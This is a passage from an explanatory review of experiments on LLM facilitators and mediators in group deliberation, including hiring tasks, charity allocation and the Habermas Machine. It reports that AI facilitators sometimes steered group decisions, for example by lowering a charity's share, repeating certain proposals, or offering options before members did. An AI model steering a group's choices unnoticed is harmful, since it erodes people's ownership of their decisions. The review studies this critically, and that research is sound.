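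It is harder to say how much individual judgment improved, because the researchers don't report how people in split groups voted. Suppose A had a majority in two thirds of the split groups. Majority voting would then have produced the right answer in about 30 groups without AI and 31 or 32 with it, and most of the benefit would disappear. If A had a majority in one third of the split groups, the totals would be about 23 without AI and 29 with it. The AI may therefore have helped partly by persuading a lone dissenter to join a majority that was already right.

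That can be valuable when a group needs everybody's agreement, as some juries do. But a committee that decides by majority would gain less, and it might no longer have a split vote to warn it that the matter is unsettled. Of the groups without AI that failed to agree on A, 74% were split. With AI, only 45% of the unsuccessful groups in the private condition and 40% in the shared one were split, and the rest agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

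The bonus may also have led some people, with or without AI, to vote with their group in the final vote despite private doubts. Each member earned an extra $1.50 only if all three voted for the best candidate, so someone who doubted the group's choice had nothing to gain by voting against it.

### Better sharing explains little of the gain

The AI was supposed to help groups by getting members to share what they knew. Córdova and colleagues provide a way to check whether it did. They worked out how many members of each group had good grounds for choosing A by the end, meaning that A had more exceptional ratings than either rival among those the member had seen or the group had mentioned. The next table combines their categories and shows how many groups voted unanimously for A:

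| Members with good grounds for choosing A | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 | 15 of 33 | 10 of 23 |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 | 11 of 13 | 16 of 23 |

Of the 46 groups with a shared facilitator, 23 had at least two members with good grounds for choosing A, a small improvement on the 18 without AI. If the 46 groups had voted correctly at the same rates as equally well-informed groups without AI, about 16 would have been right, but 26 were. Better information sharing, at least as measured here, therefore explains only one or two of the 11 additional correct groups.

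With private facilitators, it explains none of them, since fewer groups were well informed than without AI. Most of these groups' correct decisions came when at most one member had good grounds for choosing A. The others must have trusted that person, reasoned from incomplete information or guessed correctly.

The AI seems to have helped mainly after members had shared their information. Among groups with two or three well-informed members, only half agreed on A without AI, compared with 85% with private facilitators and 70% with a shared one. The AI's summaries may be part of the reason, because they listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far. Participants already knew that the candidate with the most was the best, so they didn't have to count the ratings themselves. Groups with AI also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice of candidate.

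This explanation is tentative because some categories contain only a few groups. The AI may also have affected which groups became well informed, so groups in the same row may differ in other ways. But the explanation would help account for the city experiment, where groups also had trouble using the facts they had shared.

### Why did only one AI improve decisions?

The difference between the two experiments' results is probably not due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the AI's effect come close but don't overlap. The experiments differed in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

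Group size is not a very convincing explanation. Five people may be harder to bring together than three, but in 254 of the 281 groups of five in the city experiment, everyone reported the same decision. The LLM in that experiment also got more members to contribute. Neither research team varied group size, so it may still have had an effect.

A better model might have helped, as GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o seems to have done its job competently, and that job was simpler because, unlike GPT-5, it didn't have to judge when to speak. Participants rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators for drawing out and summarizing information. Alsobay and colleagues also checked the facilitators' messages and found no real case of a facilitator introducing one of the 30 facts before a member had mentioned it.

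Timing could matter too. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds even when a group was making progress, and its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators. Participants complained of repetition, interruptions and feeling rushed. Reading these messages left them less time to weigh the facts.

Groups may not need so many interventions. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had an LLM study recorded conversations and write its own rules for when to speak and what to say. In 462 new conversations, a facilitator using these rules spoke about 25% less often than facilitators with expert-written instructions. Groups were about as productive and reported less friction. However, the researchers compared the new groups with groups from an earlier stage of the project instead of assigning people at random. The study also can't show that better timing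 leads to more accurate decisions, because its tasks (a policy discussion, a negotiation and a choice of charity) had no correct answers.

The devil's advocate messages are a more appealing explanation, but the GPT-5 experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other interventions, because most participants also received summaries and some received nudges. The groups choosing a city needed somebody to argue against Myloria, and their facilitator had no instructions to challenge an early consensus, whereas GPT-5 did. In the GPT-5 experiment, 56% of participants with private facilitators and 76% of those with a shared one saw at least one devil's advocate message, yet accuracy was exactly the same in both conditions. Other researchers have tested an AI devil's advocate on its own.

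Initial preferences probably explain more. In the city experiment, all the members had reason to favor the same wrong option, while in the hiring experiment they had reason to disagree, and one of them favored the right candidate from the start. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested the effect of initial preferences without AI, in 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even if every member was wrong, and better still if one member already favored the best candidate.

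The disagreement helped mainly by making people discuss the candidates more intensively. The contrast was even starker in an earlier experiment that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe. Half of the groups in which each member preferred a different candidate found the best one, while none of the groups that began in agreement did. Each divided group had three members and three candidates, so one member always favored the right candidate, as one was supposed to in the hiring experiment. But Stasser and Titus found no benefit in 1985 when they divided groups between two wrong candidates.

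Yet initial preferences alone can't explain why AI helped in only one of the experiments, because they were the same with and without AI. They may explain which problem the AI had to solve. In the city experiment, most groups agreed on the wrong answer, and the published totals imply that at least 180 of the 281 groups did so unanimously. In the hiring experiment, half of the groups without AI couldn't agree, although one member had reason to favor the right answer from the start. A facilitator that helps people compare their candidates and settle on one can resolve that kind of disagreement, but it might make groups more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

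This seems the most plausible explanation, and it also explains why about a third of groups without AI succeeded in each experiment, despite different standards for success. Alsobay and colleagues required only a majority to choose the best city, whereas Córdova and colleagues required everyone to vote for the best candidate. By a majority standard, more than a third of the hiring groups would probably have succeeded even without AI, which suggests that they had the easier task.

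The hiring task was also easier because participants had a simple rule for identifying the best candidate, so anyone who saw all the ratings could prove that A was best. Counting pros and cons can't settle an argument over cities in the same way, because members can disagree about what matters. Some participants might have done nearly as well with a blank table listing the ten attributes instead of the AI. Córdova and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared their AI only with no help.

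A direct test would give the GPT-5 facilitator to groups whose members all start out favoring the same wrong candidate, a harder version of the task that Córdova and colleagues suggest. If the AI still improved decisions, more of the improvement could be credited to its design. If groups only agreed faster on the wrong candidate, the gain in the first version would look much more dependent on a member already being right.

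### What changes when the AI supplies facts

The GPT-5 facilitator sometimes contributed to the content of the discussion. When it played devil's advocate, it had to pick a rival to the group's favorite and give strong reasons for choosing it. If a group was settling on B, the only rivals were A, the best candidate, and C, so even a random pick would have promoted A half the time. If a group was settling on A, the facilitator would have argued against the right answer. Still, it could use only what members had said, and it had instructions not to invent ratings.

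An AI that openly contributes content can help more, but only if it has enough information. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) had 81 teams of students choose one of four pilots for an airline. Some teams worked with a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5. In one condition, Alex had all the facts and recommended the right pilot. In another, it replaced a third team member and had only that person's share of the facts, which led it to recommend a wrong pilot. The teams didn't know how complete its information was.

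Without AI, 28% of teams chose the right pilot, compared with 68% of teams with the fully informed AI and only 29% of teams with the partly informed AI. About a third of teams with the fully informed AI still chose the wrong pilot, although the AI recommended the right one.

Teams accepted 41% of the AI's recommendations when it was partly informed, compared with 79% when it had all the facts. They also questioned the partly informed AI more often, so their errors did not come simply from following it. But in rejecting its bad advice, they failed to use its good information. Nobody could confirm the facts that only Alex held, so teams fell back on what they already believed. All eight teams that chose correctly with the partly informed AI, and six of the seven that did so without AI, had a member who favored the right pilot before the discussion. This is further evidence that groups rarely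 find an answer that none of their members favors at the start.

For many decisions, the fully informed AI is the less realistic case, because an LLM usually lacks information that only one member has. Without that information, it may help the group more by asking members what they know than by recommending an option.

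## Do AI facilitators steer groups when no answer is correct?

In the hiring experiment, one candidate was best, so Córdova and colleagues could count the groups that chose correctly. But many groups decide questions that have no correct answer, where reasonable people who know all the facts can still disagree. A council may have to divide money between parks and libraries, and our hiring panel may have to decide how much to favor experience over potential.

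When no answer is correct, researchers measure how much members agree, what they choose, who speaks, and how fair the process feels. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes other measures, such as how much participants learn and whether agreement crosses party lines.

A facilitator steers a group when it, rather than the members' own exchange, shifts what the group decides. Steering doesn't necessarily make a decision worse, but it makes the decision less the group's own. No single measure is enough to assess a facilitator's effect on a group. Members may agree because one of them wore the others down, and a process can feel fair to people who had little influence on it. A facilitator could also change what groups agree on without changing how much they agree.

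### Groups agreed no more, but seem to have chosen differently

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, measured all four things in two experiments with 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. Groups of three divided $7,200 in real money among nine charities, considering three different charities in each of three rounds. Members privately chose a percentage split, discussed it by text chat for five minutes, and then privately chose again. Groups whose members agreed more had more say over where the money went, so everyone had a reason to agree.

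The first study compared three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, in 68 groups. Each model had only a short instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. The second study, with 225 groups, used only Gemini and gave each group one round with each of the following:

- no facilitator
- a summarizing facilitator, which recapped members' views and pointed out where they agreed or differed
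- a principles-based facilitator, which looked for six common problems, such as a member going quiet or everyone agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it found one

The researchers told both facilitators in the second study to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas of their own.

The main outcome was a consensus score from 0 to 100. It compares how much members differ about the same charity with how much all their numbers differ. Identical splits get 100, and numbers that match no better than chance get about 25. If two members choose 50/30/20 and the third chooses 40/40/20, the group gets 89.

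The score can behave oddly when people divide the money almost equally. If three members each give 34% to a different charity and 33% to the other two, they score 0, the same as if each had given everything to a different charity. But a simpler measure, the change in the spread of members' allocations, also differed little between conditions, so this quirk probably doesn't explain the results. The table shows averages from the second study:

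| Per discussion | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

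Consensus rose by 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summarizing facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. Neither facilitator's increase differed significantly from the increase without AI. The facilitators had little room to raise consensus further, because all three members ended up with identical splits in at least half of the discussions without AI. By this measure, the AI did not homogenize members' positions, although a before-and-after comparison alone would have shown sharp convergence.

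Groups' choices did seem to change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing facilitator. Since the average charity received a third of each budget, 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. If every group in the second study had used the principles-based facilitator, the fund would have lost roughly $115 to other charities. In the first study, groups with Gemini gave relatively more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups without AI did.

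Parisi and colleagues planned their analyses of consensus and preferences in advance, but they describe the steering results as exploratory. There are several reasons for caution:

1. The two losses for the women's fund share one comparison group. If the groups that discussed the fund without AI happened to like it unusually well, both facilitators would appear to push against it.
2. The statistical test probably overstated the certainty. Each group discussed each charity once, so about 75 groups discussed the women's fund under each condition. With that many groups, a loss of 3.8 points could reach the reported level of significance only if the groups' averages typically varied by about 7 points. Yet in the published conversations, groups settled on anything from 0% to 50% for a charity. The test may therefore have counted the three members of a group as independent, although they had just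 talked each other into similar splits.
3. The first study had no groups without AI, so the comparison for the animal charity must rely on people from the second study.

The experiments also can't show whether different models steer groups in the same direction. The two strategies that lowered donations to the women's fund both used Gemini, and the researchers report a specific gain or loss only for Gemini's groups. The final payouts suggest that AI facilitators don't always disadvantage the fund. It received about 14% of the payout in the first study, where every group had an AI, and about 11% in the second, where a third of the discussions had none. But the studies had different participants, and how much they agreed also affected the payouts.

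After reading the conversations, Parisi and colleagues suggest that a neutral facilitator could shift a decision through repetition. When a facilitator restates an unusual proposal, it can become the one everybody else reacts to. In one discussion, a member suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change. Gemini, the facilitator, repeated the 50/50/0 split several times and asked members whether they were comfortable with it, and the group gave the orphans nothing. But Gemini also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans, and all three members preferred animals, so they might have reached the same decision without Gemini.

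This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Repeating unusual proposals would lower a charity's average share only if most of those proposals were low, or if the AI repeated the low ones more often. In the first case the AI amplifies an existing imbalance among the members, while in the second it creates one. The researchers don't distinguish between these cases.

GPT-5 mini influenced one discussion more directly. It offered three possible splits before anyone had proposed one, and a member picked the second. The instructions in the first study didn't forbid this, and a manager who quickly sets up a chatbot to run a meeting might not think to forbid it either.

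### Feeling included is different from having more say

Participants in the second study preferred having an AI facilitator to having none. Those who cared more about how the money was divided were especially likely to want one. People who preferred an AI often said it made sure everybody was heard, and nobody who preferred to go without one gave that reason.

Yet members' shares of the conversation were about as uneven with AI as without it, and members sent slightly fewer messages with it. The principles-based facilitator diagnosed uneven participation 277 times and usually responded by inviting the quiet member to speak, but this barely changed the balance. The LLM in the experiment about choosing a city did get more members to contribute. Those groups had ten minutes instead of five, and each member had facts that the others needed.

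Parisi and colleagues call this gap an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase may be too strong, because message counts don't fully measure whether people feel heard. A member who speaks once and sees their point in the next summary has some reason to feel included. But the survey gives little support for even this weaker form of inclusion. People felt no more heard with AI than without it when they rated each discussion right after it ended. The benefit appeared only when they compared the three rounds and explained their favorite.

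Two other claims in the paper are not fully supported by its data. It describes inclusion as people's primary reason for preferring AI, but this is true only when responses about the two facilitators are combined. People who preferred the summarizing facilitator praised the structure it gave the discussion more often than they praised inclusion, and people who preferred the principles-based one more often praised its questions. The paper also reports greater trust in the process, although none of its listed survey questions asks about trust.

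In the first study, people liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least, although it left members the most room to talk. It wrote about 226 words per discussion, while Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500, over four times as much as the three members combined. Companies that choose facilitators by user ratings may therefore end up with ones that write more than the group does.

A Finnish experiment could show whether AI affects what people learn as well as how they feel. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes a randomized design from spring 2026 in which groups of university students differed in whether they used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to combine their views. The outcomes include knowledge, attitudes, trust and the perceived quality of the discussion.

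Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026) have not yet published the effects of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* reports ratings only for all 470 students together. The students met in 86 small groups, each with a trained human facilitator, and wrote recommendations on how their university should regulate AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their opportunity to express their opinion 9.0 on average and the fairness of the drafting 8.4. These high ratings left little room for AI to improve how the discussions felt, so the results for knowledge and attitudes may be more informative.

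### A facilitator's task can determine which way it pushes

An AI facilitator can also steer a group because of the task its designers give it. If the group already leans one way, a facilitator told to find common ground will mostly find that shared leaning. This could encourage group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other.

Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared such a facilitator with one that looked for missing views. They had 16 master's students in four groups discuss two Dutch climate policies, compulsory energy improvements for homes and more wind power in the North Sea. Every 2.5 minutes the chat paused for an AI message. In one session, the AI summarized common ground and suggested a compromise. In the other, it worked as follows:

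1. Beforehand, the researchers used a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to construct a set of typical characters, each with particular attitudes and reasons.
2. During the discussion, the AI identified a character whose view nobody had expressed.
3. It examined the discussion from that character's perspective and looked for weak assumptions or unanswered objections.
4. It found relevant evidence in a collection of documents, then showed the group a description of the character and a counterargument.

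With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group where three of the four members initially opposed the policy. With the AI that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate, and fewer individuals moved toward their group's initial lean.

With only four groups, this is more an illustration than evidence, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. They had no groups without AI, so we can't tell whether one AI increased polarization, the other reduced it, or both. Like-minded groups don't necessarily polarize without AI. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organization, and deliberation without AI made their decisions more moderate, even in like-minded groups.

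There is better evidence that AI can add missing arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports much larger experiments in which a bot did this, but they measured the arguments people raised, not how far their positions moved.

An AI that adds missing views also steers groups, because it consistently pushes them away from their initial lean. Suppose one group averages 2 on a seven-point scale and another averages 6, and an AI that argues against each group's lean moves them to 3 and 5. Each group has heard a wider range of arguments, but the difference between the groups has halved. This may be useful in a public consultation if the groups hadn't considered the other side, but it would be a loss if they disagreed because they had different needs, as homeowners and tenants might about compulsory home improvements.

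### Small pushes add up when one model serves many groups

In a single group, a shift of a few percentage points from an AI facilitator hardly matters, because a different mix of members would change the result more. Across many groups, however, the effects of who is in each group mostly cancel out, and a consistent shift from the facilitator remains.

Suppose 10,000 groups each divide $1,000 among several charities. The amount one charity receives varies by chance between groups, with a standard deviation of $200. The same AI facilitates every group and lowers this charity's share by 2 percentage points, or $20. Nobody could notice that in one group, but across all the groups the charity loses $200,000. The standard deviation of its total due to chance is only about $20,000, because it grows with the square root of the number of groups when they vary independently.

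Now suppose that 10,000 different people facilitate instead, and each pushes five times as hard as the AI but in an unrelated direction. Their pushes would mostly cancel:

| Facilitators | Typical push in one group | Typical effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model | $20 | $200,000 |
| Five AI models with unrelated pushes, 2,000 groups each | $20 | $89,000 |
| 10,000 people with unrelated pushes | $100 | $10,000 |
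| 10,000 people whose pushes have a correlation of 0.1 | $100 | $316,000 |

The last row shows that human facilitators are not automatically safer. If they come from similar backgrounds or attend the same training, they may lean the same way. A group of 10,000 facilitators with a correlation of 0.1 counts as only about ten under the formula for the effective number of independent judgments, so it could shift the total more than the AI does.

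One facilitator could realistically serve thousands of groups. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used Stanford University's online deliberation platform between 2018 and 2025. Its automated moderator manages the speaking order and agenda and nudges quiet participants. Groups typically have 8 to 15 people, so it has probably served at least 2,000 groups. It has less room to steer them than an LLM that writes freely, but it has some influence over content because it suggests neglected arguments to individual participants.

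### Human facilitators steer too

Human moderators can steer groups too, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a perfectly neutral human. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) had 107 students, who didn't know they were in an experiment, discuss the requirements for their own political science course and then hold a binding vote. When moderators stayed neutral, 17% voted for an option with a long final paper, and support was 20.5 percentage points higher when moderators argued for it. These moderators openly took sides, so the result shows how much a moderator can influence a group, but not how much one who tries to be neutral would.

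Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe that randomly assigned leaders to discussions. On many questions, who led the meeting accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes. But Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence of effects from human facilitators when a representative sample of Tanzanian voters discussed how to use the country's natural gas revenues.

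An earlier Finnish experiment compared human and automated moderators more directly. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel prices in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform with the automated moderator. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. This suggests that the automated moderator had no large effect of its own, but each condition had only around 22 groups of about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

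Defenders of AI facilitation can also argue that its influence is easier to measure and correct, because one large test can examine a single model, whereas thousands of human facilitators each have their own habits. An organizer could randomly leave some groups without the AI and compare their decisions with those of the other groups. In the example with 10,000 groups, detecting the 2-point push with 80% probability would take about 1,570 groups with the AI and as many without it. Detecting a 5.5-point push would take about 210 of each. Researchers could also show the model the same conversation twice, with the charities' names swapped, and see whether its messages change. A human facilitator would recognize the repeated conversation.

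Detecting a facilitator's influence requires comparison groups. Humphreys and colleagues detected the influence of leaders by comparing meetings with different leaders, and they suggest that organizers could correct for it in a similar way. If one AI ran every meeting, this comparison would be impossible, however strongly the AI steered the groups.

Even when an AI's push on groups has been measured well, organizers can only partly correct for it. An organizer who adds up many groups' decisions can adjust the total, but can't tell any particular group what it would have chosen without the AI. The measurement may also stop applying when the company updates the model or the group discusses a different topic. For example, a council choosing between parks and libraries couldn't use Gemini's effect on donations to a women's charity to predict how the same model might affect its choice.

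## Do minority views survive when AI writes for the group?

A facilitator influences what members say to one another, while a mediator writes the text that the group will put its name to. People outside the group may see only that text. If a council's statement on parks and libraries omits two members' dissent, readers will assume that everyone agreed, even if the two never changed their minds.

A minority view can also disappear because its supporters give it up. A text that treats dissenters generously might even make this more likely, since they may feel that the group has heard them. Researchers therefore need to check members' opinions as well as the text. For the best-known AI mediator, the two checks produce different results.

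### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine to write statements that everyone in a small group can endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Members never speak to one another. Each deals with the system in private, much as a mediator in a labor dispute might meet each side separately. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, it works as follows:

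1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion, usually a position and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
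6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system drafts new statements in the same way, now using the critiques as well, and the members rank them.
8. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings of statements.

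The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins. If none does, the rule compares the strength of the victories. The researchers chose this kind of rule partly because near-identical drafts can't split the vote.

Suppose our hiring panel must agree on how much to favor experience over potential, and the system drafts only three statements. Statement 1 would always hire the most experienced candidate. Statement 2 would ignore experience and hire for potential. Statement 3 would favor experience but reserve one post in five for a newcomer. The second model predicts these rankings:

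| Panelist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Statement 1 | Statement 3 | Statement 2 |
| Y | Statement 3 | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
| Z | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 1 |

Y and Z prefer Statement 3 to Statement 1, and X and Y prefer it to Statement 2, so Statement 3 wins both contests two to one. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie. Z might then object that a reserved post does little good if the panel can't judge newcomers fairly. The system could add a trial task for newcomers. If X and Y don't mind the addition, Z's preference is enough for the revised statement to win.

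However, the voting rule alone does not protect minorities. If Y had ranked Statement 1 first, it would have beaten each of the others by two votes to one, and Z's least favorite statement would have become the panel's statement. Z's ranking counts as much as anyone's, but two people with the same first choice can always outvote Z. Z's protection depends on the majority being willing to compromise and on the drafting model offering a compromise the majority likes.

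### Members preferred AI statements to those of amateur mediators

The experiments included 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement their group preferred. In each round, the members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

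The AI's lead was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The AI's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators' statements. Length affected the ratings, but members still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it. Speed may be the larger practical advantage, since the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

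Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by human mediators. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized the opinions fairly.

The critiques improved the statements. In three further experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether members favored it only because they had put effort into it, Tessler and colleagues had 245 other people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

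The researchers collected all these data in 2023, using a system that ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 model. The system still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only received instructions, so training for this task clearly helped. A system built on a 2026 model would probably write better statements, and the 56% figure is weak evidence of how current AI compares with human mediators. The findings about minorities may not carry over either, because a new model could draft statements and predict rankings differently.

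### Groups became less divided, and majorities gained more often

Members rated their own positions on each question before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous one scores 100. In the three main experiments, the average score rose by 6 to 9 points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority's side adds 40 points, so the increase equals about one such switch in every five discussions.

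Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of reading group statements, and their groups became no less divided. Nobody could ask a question or answer an objection, so this was a very limited version of what the paper's summary calls an exchange of views without mediation. The comparison therefore suggests that reading a joint statement brings people together more than reading separate opinions does, but it doesn't show that AI mediation achieves more than a conversation would. When Parisi and colleagues had people divide money among charities, five minutes of ordinary chat made their choices much more alike.

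A good joint statement may produce this convergence whether a person or an AI writes it. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that members also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's.

Members started out divided in 77% of the discussions in the main experiments. The initial majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority gained supporters in 20% to 26%. On average, people's positions moved toward the majority's, but the minority gained supporters often enough to suggest that its views were not being silenced.

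A minority position can even become the majority one. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. The share of participants who agreed that the country should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% before the discussions to 51% afterwards. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

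One model wrote for all the groups, so a consistent lean in its statements could have produced such shifts, as a lean in an AI facilitator might. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned toward a position also moved toward it. The estimated relationship was positive but not statistically significant, so the statements may still have shifted opinions modestly. The assembly also had no groups without AI, so it can't show how far opinions would have moved after an ordinary discussion.

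### Critiques gave minorities more weight in the text

To measure how much a group statement reflects the minority, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they converted one sentence that clearly agreed with the position and one that clearly disagreed. They could then place every opinion and group statement along the line between the two.

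Next, they treated each statement's place on the line as a weighted average of the members' places and estimated the best-fitting weights. The minority's weight is the sum of the weights on its members' opinions. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

For example, suppose the line runs from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the majority's opinions average 0.5 and the minority's average −0.5. With a minority weight of 0.29, the statement's position is 0.71 × 0.5 − 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.21. With a weight of 0.36, it is 0.14, slightly closer to the minority. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes the objections into account.

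This is good evidence that the system did not simply write down what most members thought. The size of the increase is uncertain, however, with a 95% confidence interval for the revised weight of about 0.30 to 0.42. A more important limitation of the measure is that a statement can score 0.14 either because it explains the minority's reasons or because it is so vague that it barely leans either way. "Experience matters, among other things" might score much the same as a statement that explains why newcomers deserve a chance, though only the second would tell a reader what Z thinks.

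The line also has only two ends, so it has no separate place for a member who agrees with the majority for an unusual reason or who rejects the question altogether. An opinion's place on the line accounts for 41% of the variation in how members rated their own positions, so it captures those positions only roughly.

Minorities thus had more than their share of weight in the final text, while positions shifted on average toward the majority. This could reflect a healthy discussion in which people listened to one another, or it could mean that dissenters accepted a small concession in the wording and gave up a larger point. The measurements can't distinguish between the two.

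### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Several critics object to the system's goal, whatever its results, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes two of them. Volpe (2025) argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by communicating with one another. Volpe adds that the system rests on a misreading of its namesake, Habermas, who treats consensus as a precondition for good discussion rather than the goal discussion should be designed to reach. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that every design choice, from the training data to the voting rule, builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

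Both points apply to the hiring panel. The panel might be better off with no agreed policy, so that X and Z keep arguing their cases whenever a new post opens. The choice of voting rule is also partly moral. If Y does rank Statement 1 first and Statement 3 second, the Schulze method picks Statement 1, which Z likes least. A rule that picks the statement with the best worst ranking would choose Statement 3, because nobody ranks it last. That rule protects Z better, but it also lets a single member block what everyone else wants and rewards people who exaggerate their objections.

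Tessler and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it as the fair outcome of a discussion even if they don't agree with all of it. Common ground in this sense can be a shared list of what the group agrees and disagrees on, which it can use in later decisions.

This is a reasonable defense of what an AI mediator could do, but it fits the system they built less well. Their endorsement question asked members whether they personally agreed with the statement. A sentence such as "two of us want to hire for experience and one wants to give newcomers a chance" could be accurate and still get weak endorsement, because it gives members little to agree with. Training a system on such answers rewards wording that everyone can accept over an accurate record of a dispute. Asking members whether the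 statement correctly describes the group's views would instead reward accuracy, and the change would be easy to test.

### Does ranking statements count as deliberation?

Flechtner (2026) objects in *The Deliberative Deficit* that when participants in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked a statement highly, this showed that they found it acceptable, but not why. They may have considered one another's reasons and worked their way to common ground, or the AI may have found wording that nobody minded. Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, meaning that the evidence fits both explanations.

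Flechtner would test this with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate how far they agree with a set of considerations, such as "experienced staff need less training", and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings do. The index is

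1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Suppose the considerations of X and Z correlate at −0.5 and their rankings at −0.4. The gap is 0.1 and the index is 0.8, which is high even though they mostly disagree. They differ over policies about as much as over the considerations behind them, so each can see how the other reached their conclusion. Now suppose their considerations correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2. The gap is 0.6 and the index falls to −0.2. Something other than the considerations they discussed must explain why their rankings differ so much.

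The index would be a valuable addition to research on AI mediators, particularly for minorities, because Z can keep dissenting without lowering the group's score. The measure that Tessler and colleagues used rises only when somebody switches sides, becomes neutral or stops being neutral.

Flechtner's own data are less relevant to the Habermas Machine. They come from 1,980 simulated runs with groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents' discussions scored almost as well as human ones for respect and for giving reasons. But the index rose by only about 0.03 under the more detailed instructions, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents also started with about a third of the diversity of the human groups. Giving them distinct viewpoints based on real participants raised their diversity above the human level but did not improve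 the index in a small pilot.

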